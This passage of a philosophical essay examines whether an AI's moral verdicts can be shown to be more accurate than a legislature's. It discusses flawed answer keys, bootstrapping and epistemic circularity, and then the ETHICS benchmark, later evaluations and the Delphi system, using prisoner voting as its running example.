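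Elga argues that if Ann set aside the whole cluster of questions to avoid assuming her own answers, she would have no definite opinion of Beth as a moral judge. He compares this to asking what someone thinks of Jennifer Lopez, setting aside the fact that the Earth exists. Ann may still know that Beth is good at mathematics or film criticism, but her views on which abilities go with good moral judgment are part of the outlook she has set aside. Anyone who argues that an AI can be trusted about rights because it is so good at other things faces the same difficulty.

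Elga uses the case to show that people need not abandon their convictions whenever someone clever disagrees with them. His argument lets Ann keep her view, but a tester still lacks a rating of Beth that both women would accept. Elga limits the point to deep disagreements. If Ann and Beth agreed on most moral and political questions and differed only on abortion and a few others, Ann might well have to treat Beth as an equal.

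People who disagree about prisoner voting vary in how much common ground they have for assessing each other's judgment. Two MPs who share a view of punishment have plenty if they differ only over whether the ban should start at sentences of twelve months or two years. Someone who believes in retribution and someone who believes in equal citizenship will probably have much less.

### A gauge that checks itself

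Jonathan Vogel illustrated a related mistake with a driver who has never checked whether her fuel gauge works. She sees the needle pointing to "full" and concludes that the tank is full. Because the reading matches her conclusion, she counts the gauge as right. After doing this fifty times, with the needle at various levels, she has counted fifty successes and decides that the gauge is reliable.

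Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Stewart Cohen called the same problem "easy knowledge", because the driver seems to have learned that her gauge works from a check that a broken gauge would also have passed. Elga argues that a person who compares verdicts with an equal, and assumes each time they disagree that the other made the mistake, is bootstrapping in the same way.

A moral tester who treats her own verdicts as correct will always find that she is right, because she has no independent check like the dipstick a driver can put in the tank. Few people would reason this way openly, but the circle is harder to notice when it has more steps. Developers might write an answer key, train an AI until it agrees with the key, and then cite the AI's verdicts as evidence that the key was right. Nguyen describes a human version, the runaway echo chamber, in which someone with flawed judgment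 chooses advisers who share the flaws and becomes more confident because they agree. He stresses that this can happen to people who are neither lazy nor dishonest.

Scoring an AI against someone else's verdicts is better than this, because the AI can fail the test. How much the tester learns about the AI's accuracy then depends on how good those verdicts are.

### What a flawed answer key does to the scores

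A moral judge's agreement with a panel of sensible people is some evidence that the judge is accurate, because the panel is presumably right fairly often. But how much evidence it provides depends on facts that can't be determined from the agreement score.

Suppose a panel writes the answer key for 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 800 of them right. An AI is right 95% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to the panel's. It will correctly answer about 760 of the 800 questions that the panel got right and about 190 of the 200 that the panel got wrong. The AI will therefore match the key on about 760 questions where both are right and about 10 where both are wrong, because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. Its score will be about 770 out of 1,000, or 77%. A second AI that has learned to copy the panel will score 100%, although it is right only 80% of the time.

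Of the 230 answers that the tester marks wrong, 190 are correct. The panel got those 190 cases wrong, and they are the cases that would justify giving the AI authority over people like the panel.

In general, if the judge's accuracy is *a*, the key's accuracy is *k* and their mistakes are independent, the expected score is

*s* = *ak* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *k*).

The scores below assume an answer key that is right 80% of the time. The formula gives the independent judges' scores, and the other judges' scores follow from how much each one copies.

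| Judge | Accuracy | Score against the key |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong | 100% | 80% |
| Right 95% of the time, independent of the panel | 95% | 77% |
| The same judge, copying the panel on a random half of the questions | 87.5% | 88.5% |
| Copy of the panel | 80% | 100% |
| Right 60% of the time, independent of the panel | 60% | 56% |

Training the 95% judge to agree with the panel would raise its score but lower its accuracy. Training the 60% judge this way would raise both, so a flawed key can still help teach a judge that is less accurate than the panel. The key can also rank judges correctly if their mistakes are independent of the panel's and the panel is right more than half the time. With this key, each extra percentage point of accuracy would then add 0.6 points to the score.

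A tester who knew the panel's accuracy, *k*, could calculate the AI's accuracy, *a*, from its score, *s*, using *a* = (*s* + *k* − 1)/(2*k* − 1). If the panel is right 80% of the time, a score of 77% means that the AI is right 95% of the time. If the panel is right 90% of the time, the same score means the AI is right about 84% of the time, and if the panel is never wrong, it means 77%. The score would also fit a panel that is right 20% of the time and an AI that is right 5% of the time. To choose among these possibilities, the tester needs to know how accurate the panel is, but the panel is itself a moral judge with no track record. Statisticians can sometimes estimate accuracy from patterns of agreement among several judges, but they need assumptions about how the judges' errors are related.

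It is a large assumption that an AI that learned from human writing makes its mistakes independently of the panel's. If all 50 of the AI's mistakes fell among the 200 questions that the panel got wrong, its score would rise from 77% to 85%. But a judge that shared all 200 of the panel's mistakes and added 150 of its own would also score 85%, while being right only 65% of the time. Even a tester who knew that the panel was right about exactly 800 questions could not tell these two judges apart by their scores.

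Something like this happened to the columnist Marilyn vos Savant in 1990, in a dispute that Cosker-Rowland recounts. A reader asked her about a game show in which a contestant picks one of three doors, hoping for a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. Vos Savant said the contestant should switch. Professors and people with doctorates in mathematics wrote in to tell her she was wrong, and anyone grading her against an answer key compiled from their letters would have marked her answer incorrect. The controversy faded only after her magazine collected the results of around 1,000 school experiments, which showed that she was right.

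The schools could settle the Monty Hall problem by experiment because people on either side of the argument could count the cars and goats and get the same result. Benchmark makers often get their labels from crowdworkers, and they can likewise correct those labels when they have a more reliable source to compare them with. No classroom experiment can settle whether prisoners should have the right to vote.

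### Certifying a judge by its character

One way to resist the first premise is to look for signs of good judgment other than a record of correct verdicts. In his 1951 article *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, John Rawls described "competent moral judges" as people who have at least normal intelligence, know how the world works and what common actions lead to, and reason with an open mind. They also know their own prejudices and try to correct for them, and they can consider other people's interests with sympathy. Rawls deliberately kept verdicts and principles out of the definition, so someone with no opinion about abortion could use it to decide whether Ann and Beth were competent.

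A tester could apply much of this to an AI. People on both sides of a moral dispute can check whether the AI knows the likely effects of a law, or whether it changes its conclusion when someone exposes an error in its reasoning. If these traits make a judge more likely to be right, the tester has evidence of accuracy without an answer key.

However, the traits don't separate the two sides of a contested question. It would be hard to show that the five dissenters in *Hirst* were less intelligent, informed or open-minded than the twelve judges in the majority. Rawls avoided such cases by counting a verdict as a considered judgment only if competent judges had, by and large, reached the same verdict in similar cases. He wanted to find principles that would explain those settled verdicts and could then guide people in harder cases. But two sets of principles may both explain why slavery is wrong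 and still give different answers about whether prisoners should vote.

People also disagree about which traits make someone a good moral judge. Singer has suggested that moral experts reason logically, understand moral concepts, know the major ethical theories and the relevant facts, and have time to reflect. McGrath told Pierson and Gibert that an undergraduate who had paid attention in an introductory course would nearly meet these criteria, and that philosophy professors who meet all of them disagree about all kinds of moral questions. She has also written that the best moral training might come from virtuous parents who spend little time on arguments, rather than from ethics courses.

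Alvin Goldman asked more generally how a novice could choose between two experts whose arguments he can't follow. The novice can watch them debate, see which of them other experts support, look at their credentials, ask whether either has something to gain, and check their track records. Nguyen reports that Goldman considered the track record the most promising. For example, a car owner who may not understand a mechanic's diagnosis can still tell whether the car starts.

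People trust most of the other signs because somebody has compared them with results, so these signs may not offer a way round the first premise. As Nguyen points out, a licence in aeronautical engineering is reassuring because aeroplanes rarely fall out of the sky. Few outsiders can judge particle physics, but nuclear engineering depends on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Nguyen doubts that any field with visible results depends on moral judgment in that way. Without such a connection, it is hard to say how far eloquence or a doctorate in ethics improves a person's chance of being right about prisoners' right to vote.

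Evidence of bias is less circular. People have seen money and self-interest distort judgment in so many other fields that it would be surprising if morality were an exception.

### Standards that both sides accept

McGrath's demand for an uncontroversial check may also be too strict. Jason Decker and Daniel Groll point out that some young-earth creationists accept that the fossil record makes the Earth look very old, but say that God planted the fossils, so they don't accept them as a check on the Earth's age. If a check has to satisfy everyone, it seems to follow that geologists don't know that the Earth is more than 10,000 years old.

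Cosker-Rowland answers on McGrath's behalf that both sides accept a more general standard against believing in extra kinds of things that explain nothing further. Nearly everyone who has considered this standard uses it to dismiss the Loch Ness monster, and it also counts against the planted fossils. So a check can be good enough if it uses standards both sides share, even when one side rejects the result. Waldron asks for something similar in arguments about procedures.

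Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, tries to meet that requirement for moral questions. He starts from McGrath's concession to another critic, Nathan King, that abolitionists had good reason to trust their own judgment over that of their opponents, many of whom had money at stake in the slave trade. McGrath then asked whether anyone could say the same of one side in a current controversy. Sherman answers that we can say it of supporters of same-sex marriage and of equality between men and women.

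He first considers some advantages that he would like to claim, such as having studied ethics, living among gay people and having heard moving sermons on the subject. His opponents could describe most of these as corrupting influences. So he proposes that a person may claim an advantage only on three conditions:

- Most people who have a view on the matter agree that it is an advantage.
- The opponents who lack it would probably have to admit this if they thought about it.
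- There is a plausible explanation of why they haven't noticed that they lack it.

Sherman thinks a willingness to reconsider one's views meets these conditions, because someone who refuses to consider alternatives will almost certainly never correct a mistake, and most people recognise dogmatism as a fault in their opponents. He makes a similar case about the habit of favouring existing arrangements, because almost everyone believes that some past moral reform was right and that people resisted it for a generation or more. His third example is training to recognise common errors of reasoning, such as noticing only evidence that confirms what one already thinks.

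The argument requires that most of the people who avoid these faults agree with Sherman, and somebody could, in principle, use a survey to find out whether they do. It doesn't require most of his allies to be better judges than most of his opponents.

An opponent of the ban on prisoner voting could use Sherman's method and attribute the rule's survival since 1870 to attachment to the status quo. But a supporter could reply that MPs debated the ban in 2011 and voted to support it, and that judges have prejudices too.

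Sherman admits this weakness. He has no hard evidence for his claims about his opponents, and he has given only half of the argument, because he has not shown that he is free of equally bad faults. He has looked for such faults in himself but has not found any. He therefore treats each claim of bias as a hypothesis to test. For example, if people oppose assisted suicide partly because they dislike thinking about their own deaths, then people who have had to confront death should be more likely to approve of it.

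This is probably the best of the replies to McGrath, because it offers evidence that one judge is more reliable than another without assuming who is right. It would favour an AI over MPs if researchers showed that the AI was less dogmatic and had no comparable faults of its own. It would not produce an accuracy figure such as eighty-five in a hundred.

### Being persuaded

A person can also judge someone else's track record by her own changes of mind. McGrath imagines two people whose past disagreements have usually ended with the same person coming round to the other's view after further reflection. That person then has some reason to trust the other on the questions about which they still disagree. Nguyen gives the example of an academic adviser whose new arguments regularly lead him to revise his considered judgments.

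Suppose an MP disagrees with an AI about twenty laws, studies its arguments, and changes her mind about fifteen of them. The AI's score still depends on her own judgment, as the second premise requires, but it is better evidence than simple agreement because she initially disagreed. However, an AI that was merely persuasive would produce the same record, and another MP who read the same arguments might change his mind about only two laws. The two MPs would then have different estimates of the AI's reliability, and the legislature would have no obvious way to combine them.

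McGrath mentions a kind of feedback that doesn't depend on anyone changing their mind. Many people think societies do worse when they act immorally, so unrest in a society is some evidence of injustice. She concludes that morality differs from weather forecasting in degree, and that people get some evidence about who is more reliable. Unrest is weak evidence, since a just reform can provoke it too.

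### Perception has no outside check either

The demand for a check that doesn't use moral judgment may seem unfair, because nobody can meet the corresponding demand for eyesight. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who believes there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. The obvious check is to go and look, which relies on the senses. A camera doesn't avoid the problem, because somebody has to look at the photograph, or at whatever instrument reads it.

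Alston distinguishes logical circularity from epistemic circularity. An argument is logically circular if its conclusion is among its premises. A track-record argument for the reliability of perception is not, because its premises are claims like "at this time she believed that there was a goldfinch, and there was", and none of them says that perception is reliable. But the person making the argument relies on perception to assert the second half of each premise, which makes the argument epistemically circular. Even if 97% of the beliefs in a large sample turned out to be true, somebody would have had to use their senses to find that out.

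Successful predictions don't break the circle, because people have to observe whether the predictions came true. Alston thinks the same problem probably applies to memory, introspection and reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* also says that nobody can show such basic sources of belief to be reliable without relying on them at some point.

Alston held that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. Other philosophers dispute this, and *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* argues that his position is "more costly than even he thought". But hardly anyone stops trusting their eyes because eyesight has no outside check. If moral judgment is also a basic source of belief, the lack of such a check is no reason to call it unreliable, and a defender of the AI may object to holding a moral judge to a test that eyesight would fail.

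That is a good reply to someone who doubts all moral judgment, but it helps much less in deciding between an AI and a legislature, because both can appeal to it. Ann can use her moral judgment to confirm that her verdicts are mostly right, and Beth can use hers to confirm the opposite verdicts. If circular support is acceptable, both have it, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

This problem seldom arises with perception, because people who look out of the same window generally see the same bird. They rarely have to choose whose eyesight to trust, although their agreement is not an independent check, since they need their senses to learn what the others saw. Suppose that half the population always saw a goldfinch where the other half saw a sparrow, that each half found its own observations consistent, and that no photograph or captured bird ever got them to agree. Each half could compile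 an excellent track record, judged by its own observations, so someone appointing an official birdwatcher could not use either record to choose between the halves.

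## The ETHICS benchmark and tests of moral verdicts

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a benchmark of more than 130,000 examples that tests how well language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text) predict moral judgments. To avoid disputes over the right answers, it focuses on judgments that most people share.

### What the questions are like

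Most of the scenarios came from crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, and they had to pass a qualification test before writing anything. The benchmark has five parts:

- **Justice.** Workers described how one person usually treats another, then wrote reasonable and unreasonable explanations for treating them differently. In an item of this form, a manager who normally interviews every qualified applicant might turn one away, and the model would have to say whether her red hair or her forged reference was a reasonable explanation. Other items are about what people deserve.
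- **Virtue.** A customer gets too much change and returns it at once. The model has to recognise that "honest" describes her and "resentful" does not.
- **Deontology**, the ethics of duties. Someone asks for their dog to be walked now. It is a reasonable excuse that the dog had a walk half an hour ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk theirs.
- **Utilitarianism.** One person bites into an apple that turns out to be sour, and another bites into a capsule of laundry detergent. The model has to rank the apple as the more pleasant experience.
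- **Commonsense morality.** A narrator says "I kicked my dog", and the model has to say whether this was clearly wrong. About half of these items are longer posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and other users vote on whether they were to blame.

The questions in the ETHICS benchmark test less than you would expect from the names of its parts. The utilitarianism items only require a model to pick which of two experiences a typical person would like better, which a Kantian could do just as well as a utilitarian. But a utilitarian deciding whether prisoners should vote would have to add up the effects on prisoners, victims and everyone else.

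### Filtering for agreement

Other people then labelled the items again, and Hendrycks and colleagues discarded those with too little agreement.

| Items | Who labelled them again | What the researchers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Justice, deontology, short commonsense | 5 workers | Items on which at least 4 agreed |
| Virtue | 3 workers | Traits on which all 3 agreed |
| Utilitarianism | 7 workers | Sets whose ranking a majority confirmed |
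| Long commonsense | Reddit users, with at least 100 votes | Posts with at least 95% of votes for one verdict |

The ETHICS team avoided asking for scenarios on divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment, and removed highly political posts from the Reddit material. A question about prisoner voting would have had little chance of being included.

The five-worker filter is less strict than it seems. If the public were evenly split on a question, five workers chosen at random would still have a 37.5% chance of dividing at least four to one, compared with about 98% if 95% of the public agreed. The answer recorded in the key for an evenly split question would be random. A few contested questions may therefore have passed the filter, but a tester could learn almost nothing from their labels.

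Hendrycks and colleagues filtered the items to keep unambiguous ones, which is reasonable for testing whether a model has grasped the basics. But this makes the benchmark unsuitable for comparing an AI with a legislature. The two can differ in accuracy only on questions where they disagree, and they are unlikely to disagree about clear cases, such as whether it is wrong to kick a dog.

The researchers collected about 1,000 contentious Reddit posts, on which voters had split roughly evenly, and published no correct answers for them. They tested only whether a model's predictions were less confident on these posts than on the clear cases. The models of the time did badly, scoring between 56% and 69% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

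Later datasets have handled disagreement in different ways. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, also excluded items its labellers disagreed on. *Scruples* (2020), a collection of 32,000 real-life anecdotes, includes the spread of opinion about each one, which shows how divided people were but not which side was right.

### How models have scored

Hendrycks and colleagues scored the utilitarianism and commonsense parts one answer at a time. In the other three parts, related items are grouped, and a model gets credit only if it answers the whole group correctly. Random guessing on groups of four yes-or-no items would score about 6%, and a model that was right about 90% of individual items would get about 66% of the groups, assuming its mistakes were unrelated. The researchers also made a "hard" test from the items that were most difficult for two smaller models.

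Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage correct on the ordinary test, then on the hard one. ALBERT-xxlarge, the best model on average, was trained on thousands of ETHICS examples. GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, was given only a handful of examples in its instructions.

| Part | Guessing | GPT-3 | ALBERT-xxlarge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 6.3 | 15.2 / 11.9 | 59.9 / 38.2 |
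| Deontology | 6.3 | 15.9 / 9.5 | 64.1 / 37.2 |
| Virtue | 8.2 | 18.2 / 9.5 | 64.1 / 37.8 |
| Utilitarianism | 50.0 | 73.7 / 64.8 | 81.9 / 67.4 |
| Commonsense | 50.0 | 73.3 / 66.0 | 85.1 / 59.0 |
| Average | 24.2 | 39.3 / 32.3 | 71.0 / 47.9 |

Models released in 2025 answer most of the short commonsense items correctly. *ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with ten ways of wording the instructions. With the best wording for each model, GPT-4.1 scored 96%, Claude Sonnet 4 94%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 93% and DeepSeek-V3.1 92%. These scores are not comparable with the averages above, because those include the all-or-nothing groups.

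The same four models scored only 59% to 66% on anecdotes from *Scruples*. The drop is partly because each anecdote has five possible verdicts instead of two. The anecdotes are also messier, and an answer counts as wrong whenever it differs from the community's verdict, even if the community was divided. A low score could therefore reflect poor judgment or defensible minority opinions.

Scores can also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested reward models, which developers use during training to score another model's answers. They presented pairs of ETHICS items and counted how often the reward model scored the better one higher. One leading reward model did so for 39.4% of matched commonsense pairs, which is worse than guessing. When the prompt gave clearer instructions, it did so for 99.6%. The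 low first score was mostly a fault in the test, but published alone it would have looked like a serious moral failing in the model.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Even after the filtering, some labels are doubtful. Auditors who reviewed a sample disagreed with the crowdworkers on 19% of the utilitarianism pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism prompts and 8% of the deontology prompts couldn't be answered without more context. Another 18% of the deontology prompts didn't test ethics, because a model could answer them just by knowing what is physically impossible.

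If the sample was typical, a judge who agreed with the auditors about every utilitarianism pair would score about 81%. ALBERT-xxlarge scored 81.9% on the ordinary test in 2020. To score 95%, a model would have to match the crowdworkers on at least 14 of every 19 pairs where the auditors think the crowdworkers were wrong. The auditors could be mistaken too. But both groups only had to judge which of two experiences a typical person would find more pleasant, which should be far easier than deciding what the right to vote requires.

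Some disagreement is cultural. Hendrycks and colleagues asked English-speaking workers in India to label the short commonsense items, and the majority verdicts matched the original key 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspected that unfamiliar idioms caused many of the mismatches but didn't test this, and some mismatches may have reflected real differences of moral opinion.

### Whether an ethics benchmark is possible

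LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that better labelling would not help because nobody can build a benchmark for ethics. A benchmark needs a ground truth, and they say ethics has none if there are no moral facts. So when researchers report how ethical a model is, they take a side in the dispute over moral realism, usually without noticing.

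LaCroix and Luccioni's main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players decide whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A developer could score a car's software by how often it made the same choice as most players. LaCroix and Luccioni object that this would measure the software's agreement with the players' opinions, and that what people say they would do doesn't settle what anyone ought to do. They add that philosophers design moral dilemmas to have no right answer, so dilemmas are a poor source of test questions.

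In the version published in 2025, LaCroix and Luccioni consider the objection that a developer might be able to test for ethics without moral facts, just as a developer can test whether a model recognises pictures of unicorns even though unicorns don't exist. They answer that the unicorn test works because people agree about what a unicorn looks like. A similar test could measure knowledge of social conventions, but the developer should then say that this is what it measures and whose conventions they are.

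Hendrycks and colleagues write both that they use ETHICS to assess a model's "knowledge of basic concepts of morality" and that models "predict widespread moral judgments". Their method supports the second description much better than the first.

The claim of impossibility is harder to defend. Constructivists reject independent moral facts but still think some moral answers are correct, so a tester may still have something to measure even if realism is false. LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that, even if realism is true, no dataset can cover the endless rare situations in the world, and a model may fail badly in one that nobody thought to include. That danger is real, but driving tests can't cover every situation either, and they still keep some dangerous people off the road.

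A defender of ETHICS can use the same comparison to make a more modest claim, that clear cases set a minimum standard. A realist, a constructivist and a pollster would all expect a competent judge to condemn kicking a dog, so the tester doesn't have to choose between their theories. A model that often got such questions wrong would be unfit to review legislation.

LaCroix and Luccioni could answer that widespread agreement is still only convention. In a slaveholding society, a filter for agreement could have kept items that counted abolitionist answers as wrong, as Waluchow's standard might have. The minimum standard is therefore only as good as the consensus behind it. It seems safe for items about kicking dogs, but a tester should be more careful with items about who owes obedience to whom.

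### What most evaluations compare models with

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, also want researchers to stop relying on ground truth, except in "extreme cases". They surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. They searched academic databases, then followed citations to and from the papers they found until nothing new appeared. All but one tested verdicts, and 52 of the 69 (75%) compared those verdicts with a reference standard such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' opinions. Only 28 (41%) checked whether models were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions.

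They point out that when reasonable people disagree, a researcher has to combine their judgments to get a single answer key, and that the result may be incoherent. Suppose three labellers consider a ban on prisoner voting, and all accept that it violates a right if it limits that right without a good reason. Ana thinks it limits a right without a good reason. Ben thinks it limits a right but has a good reason. Cara thinks the reason is bad, but that voting is a privilege, so the ban limits no right. Two of the three therefore think the ban limits a right, two think it has no good reason, and two think it doesn't violate a right. A key that recorded all three majority views would contradict itself, even though each labeller's views are consistent.

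Snoswell and colleagues would rather test whether a model is reasonable. This includes checking that its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, which only 10 of the 69 papers (15%) did. They also want researchers to assess the reasons a model gives, as a later benchmark called MoReBench does. Such a test would fail an AI that endorsed taking the vote from left-handed people. On prisoner voting it would presumably accept either answer, because informed people who take rights seriously have given both. An AI and a legislature that disagreed about the ban could both get full marks, so this test also sets a minimum standard and can't show that either is more accurate.

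### From settled questions to contested ones

A supporter of the AI might accept all this and still argue that a model with a nearly perfect record on clear cases probably also judges hard cases better than a legislature does. People often reason this way, as when a hospital prefers to give a hard case to a doctor who never misses a textbook diagnosis.

A score on settled questions can't by itself show how accurate a judge is on contested ones. Two judges could give the same answers to every settled question and opposite answers to every contested one. They would get the same score on any benchmark made of settled questions. But if each contested question has one correct answer, yes or no, and one judge answers 80% of them correctly, the other answers only 20% correctly.

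A pair of perfect opposites is artificial, but milder versions are common. The twelve judges in the *Hirst* majority and the five dissenters would presumably all do well on ETHICS, as would most MPs on either side of the debate about the ban. When nearly everyone passes a test, passing it is very weak evidence of being right on the questions that still divide them.

Suppose that half of all candidate judges are good at contested questions and half are poor, and that 99% of the good ones and 95% of the poor ones pass a test of clear cases. A candidate who passes then has a 51% chance of being good at contested questions, up from 50%, while one who fails has a chance of about 17%. Clear cases can therefore set a useful minimum standard, but they do almost nothing to identify the best judge.

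Success on settled questions would count for more than this only if at least two things were true. The model would have to answer them with an ability that also works on contested questions, rather than by recalling what people usually say. Disagreement on the contested questions would also have to come largely from mistakes that this ability corrects.

#### Whether the same ability is at work

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested something close to the first condition. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the model did well because similar text was common in its training data. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios so that the meaning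 changed but the wording stayed similar.

They randomly assigned American participants to rate either the original scenarios or the reworded ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and kept the answers of 374 people who passed an attention check. They also gave both versions to four models, ten times each. One, Centaur, is a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

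| Who rated the scenarios | Correlation with human ratings, original wording | Correlation with human ratings, new wording | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

One scenario described a person working on a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People rated this 2.6 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. When the prisoners became "rightfully convicted", the human average fell to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only to 3.81. The model's ratings had almost perfectly matched people's on the original scenarios, but that record was a poor guide to how it would rate the new ones.

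The experiment measured the models against human opinion, so it showed that they diverged from people, not that they were wrong. Some of the new scenarios were very strange (one involves closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito), and the four models are now old. Thomas and colleagues ran a related check on newer models using 200 pairs of ETHICS items, with a small edit separating the two items in each pair. Half of the edits were meant to change the right answer and half were not. With the instructions that worked best for each model, accuracy on the edited items mostly fell by only two to five percentage points.

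So a developer today would probably not see failures as crude as GPT-4o-mini's, but subtler ones remain. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports how much models' moral verdicts depend on the words "yes" and "no" and on the order of the options. The size of Claude Opus 5's overall bias was 0.32 with its reasoning mode off and 0.04 at the maximum reasoning setting, where zero means no bias. A tester relying on a model's record would need to know that the same setting, as well as the same ability, had produced it.

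A model could also score well on ETHICS by remembering the answers, without any ability that would help it with a new law. ETHICS has been public since 2020. Snoswell and colleagues found that 66 of the 69 papers used fixed sets of questions, and warn that newer models may have trained on widely available benchmarks.

#### Where the disagreement comes from

Even a model that fully understands the clear cases may have no advantage on contested ones. Some disagreements about rights do come from errors. An MP may support the ban on prisoners voting because he wrongly believes that it reduces reoffending, or because he hasn't noticed that his argument would also justify taking the vote from people who owe fines. If most disputes were like this, a model with accurate facts and consistent reasoning would probably be right more often than the MP.

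Other disagreements come from the weight people give to different values. Someone who cares most about punishment and someone who cares most about equal citizenship can both see that kicking a dog is wrong, that honest customers return extra change, and that red hair is no reason to turn down an applicant. Because their values lead to the same answers in these cases, adding more items like them would not show which person better weighs a serious crime against the right to vote.

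The best argument for the inference is that settled cases can rule out some principles. British law lets people vote while they are in prison for not paying fines. If everyone agrees that it should, then the principle that anyone in prison forfeits the vote is false, and supporters of the ban on prisoners voting need a narrower one. With enough varied cases, an AI might rule out every principle that supports the ban, or every principle that condemns it.

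This could work for some questions, but there is reason to expect it to fail for many. People on both sides have long argued from settled cases, and a question tends to stay contested when each side still has principles that fit those cases. The AI would have to find a settled case everyone had overlooked, or an implication nobody had worked out. If it did, it could show the argument to the legislature, and MPs could check it themselves without relying on the AI's benchmark score.

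## Delphi and the dispute over machine moral judgment

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online, a system that gave a moral verdict on any action a visitor typed in. The verdict on "helping a friend" was "It's good", and the verdict on "helping a friend spread fake news" was "It's bad". The researchers had trained Delphi to predict what people would say about everyday situations, and it did this well. The researchers and their critics then argued about whether predicting moral opinion has much to do with judging correctly.

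### The Commonsense Norm Bank

For *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a version of Google's T5 language model that specialised in common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments they compiled from five existing datasets.

| Source | What it contains | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb about situations from Reddit, an advice column and short stories | 1,449,134 |
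| Moral Stories | Moral and immoral actions in stories written by crowdworkers | 144,000 |
| Scruples | Pairs of actions, with a verdict on which is worse | 28,296 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Social media posts, with labels for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Short commonsense scenarios | 20,948 |

The Norm Bank is a much smaller sample of moral opinion than its item count suggests. Social Chemistry supplied 87% of the items, but it has only about 292,000 rules of thumb, so many of the 1.45 million items drawn from it must be variants of one another. The researchers turned statements into questions, changed tenses and added context. They also reversed judgments, pairing "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" with a statement calling the same thing rude, which Delphi had to reject.

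The labels came from crowdworkers, most of whom were white and American in the datasets that recorded demographics. Jiang and colleagues kept the labels unchanged. They present their approach as a large-scale version of the procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, but they did not select for competent judges or settled questions, both of which Rawls required.

Delphi had two main tasks. Given a situation, it had to label the action good, bad or discretionary (a matter of personal choice) and add a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral statement, it had to predict whether society in general would agree. In both tasks, it was trained to reproduce the recorded answer.

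### What the 92.8% measured

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi gave the correct judgment 92.8% of the time on examples it had not seen in training. They compared it with GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model at the time, with and without sample answers in its instructions.

| System | Overall score | Good, discretionary or bad | Bad or not bad | Agree or disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 92.8 | 80.4 | 93.5 | 98.0 |
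| GPT-3, 30 sample answers | 82.8 | 49.9 | 68.9 | 82.2 |
| GPT-3, no sample answers | 60.2 | 41.7 | 52.3 | 68.1 |
| Always giving the commonest label | – | 40.6 | 66.1 | 50.0 |

The last three columns show how often each system matched the recorded label. Delphi's overall score comes from a different test. The researchers showed each answer in a random sample of Delphi's short answers to three crowdworkers and asked whether it was plausible. Majorities accepted 91.2% of its answers about situations and 94.3% of its answers about statements, for an average of 92.8%.

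Plausibility is a lower standard than correctness. A fair-minded rater could find both "it's okay" and "it's wrong" plausible as verdicts on denying prisoners the vote. A system could therefore get full marks on a contested question whichever side it took.

GPT-3's overall figure of 60.2% is an average of label matches, not plausibility ratings, so it isn't comparable with Delphi's 92.8%. The mismatch doesn't exaggerate Delphi's lead, though, because Delphi averages nearly 96% on the same label tests. A bigger advantage was that Delphi had trained on almost 1.4 million items in the same style and from the same sources as the test. In a later version of the work, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), Jiang, Hwang and colleagues report that the newer GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored about 79% without sample answers. These models may have lost some marks through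 poor judgment, and others because the format was unfamiliar or their answers differed from the crowd's.

Delphi had learned more than a list of answers. The researchers wrote 259 situations whose details changed the natural verdict, and Delphi got 88.7% of them right, while GPT-3's best score was 75.4%. For example, both systems gave a negative verdict on mowing the lawn late at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed for someone who lives in the middle of nowhere.

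### The public demonstration

Visitors soon found answers that were hard to defend. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that people could easily get racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from the website. Delphi also approved of spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's own children, and objected only when the amount was $15 billion. Nautilus' *AI Is Already Making Moral Choices for Us. Now What?* reports that Delphi called becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable".

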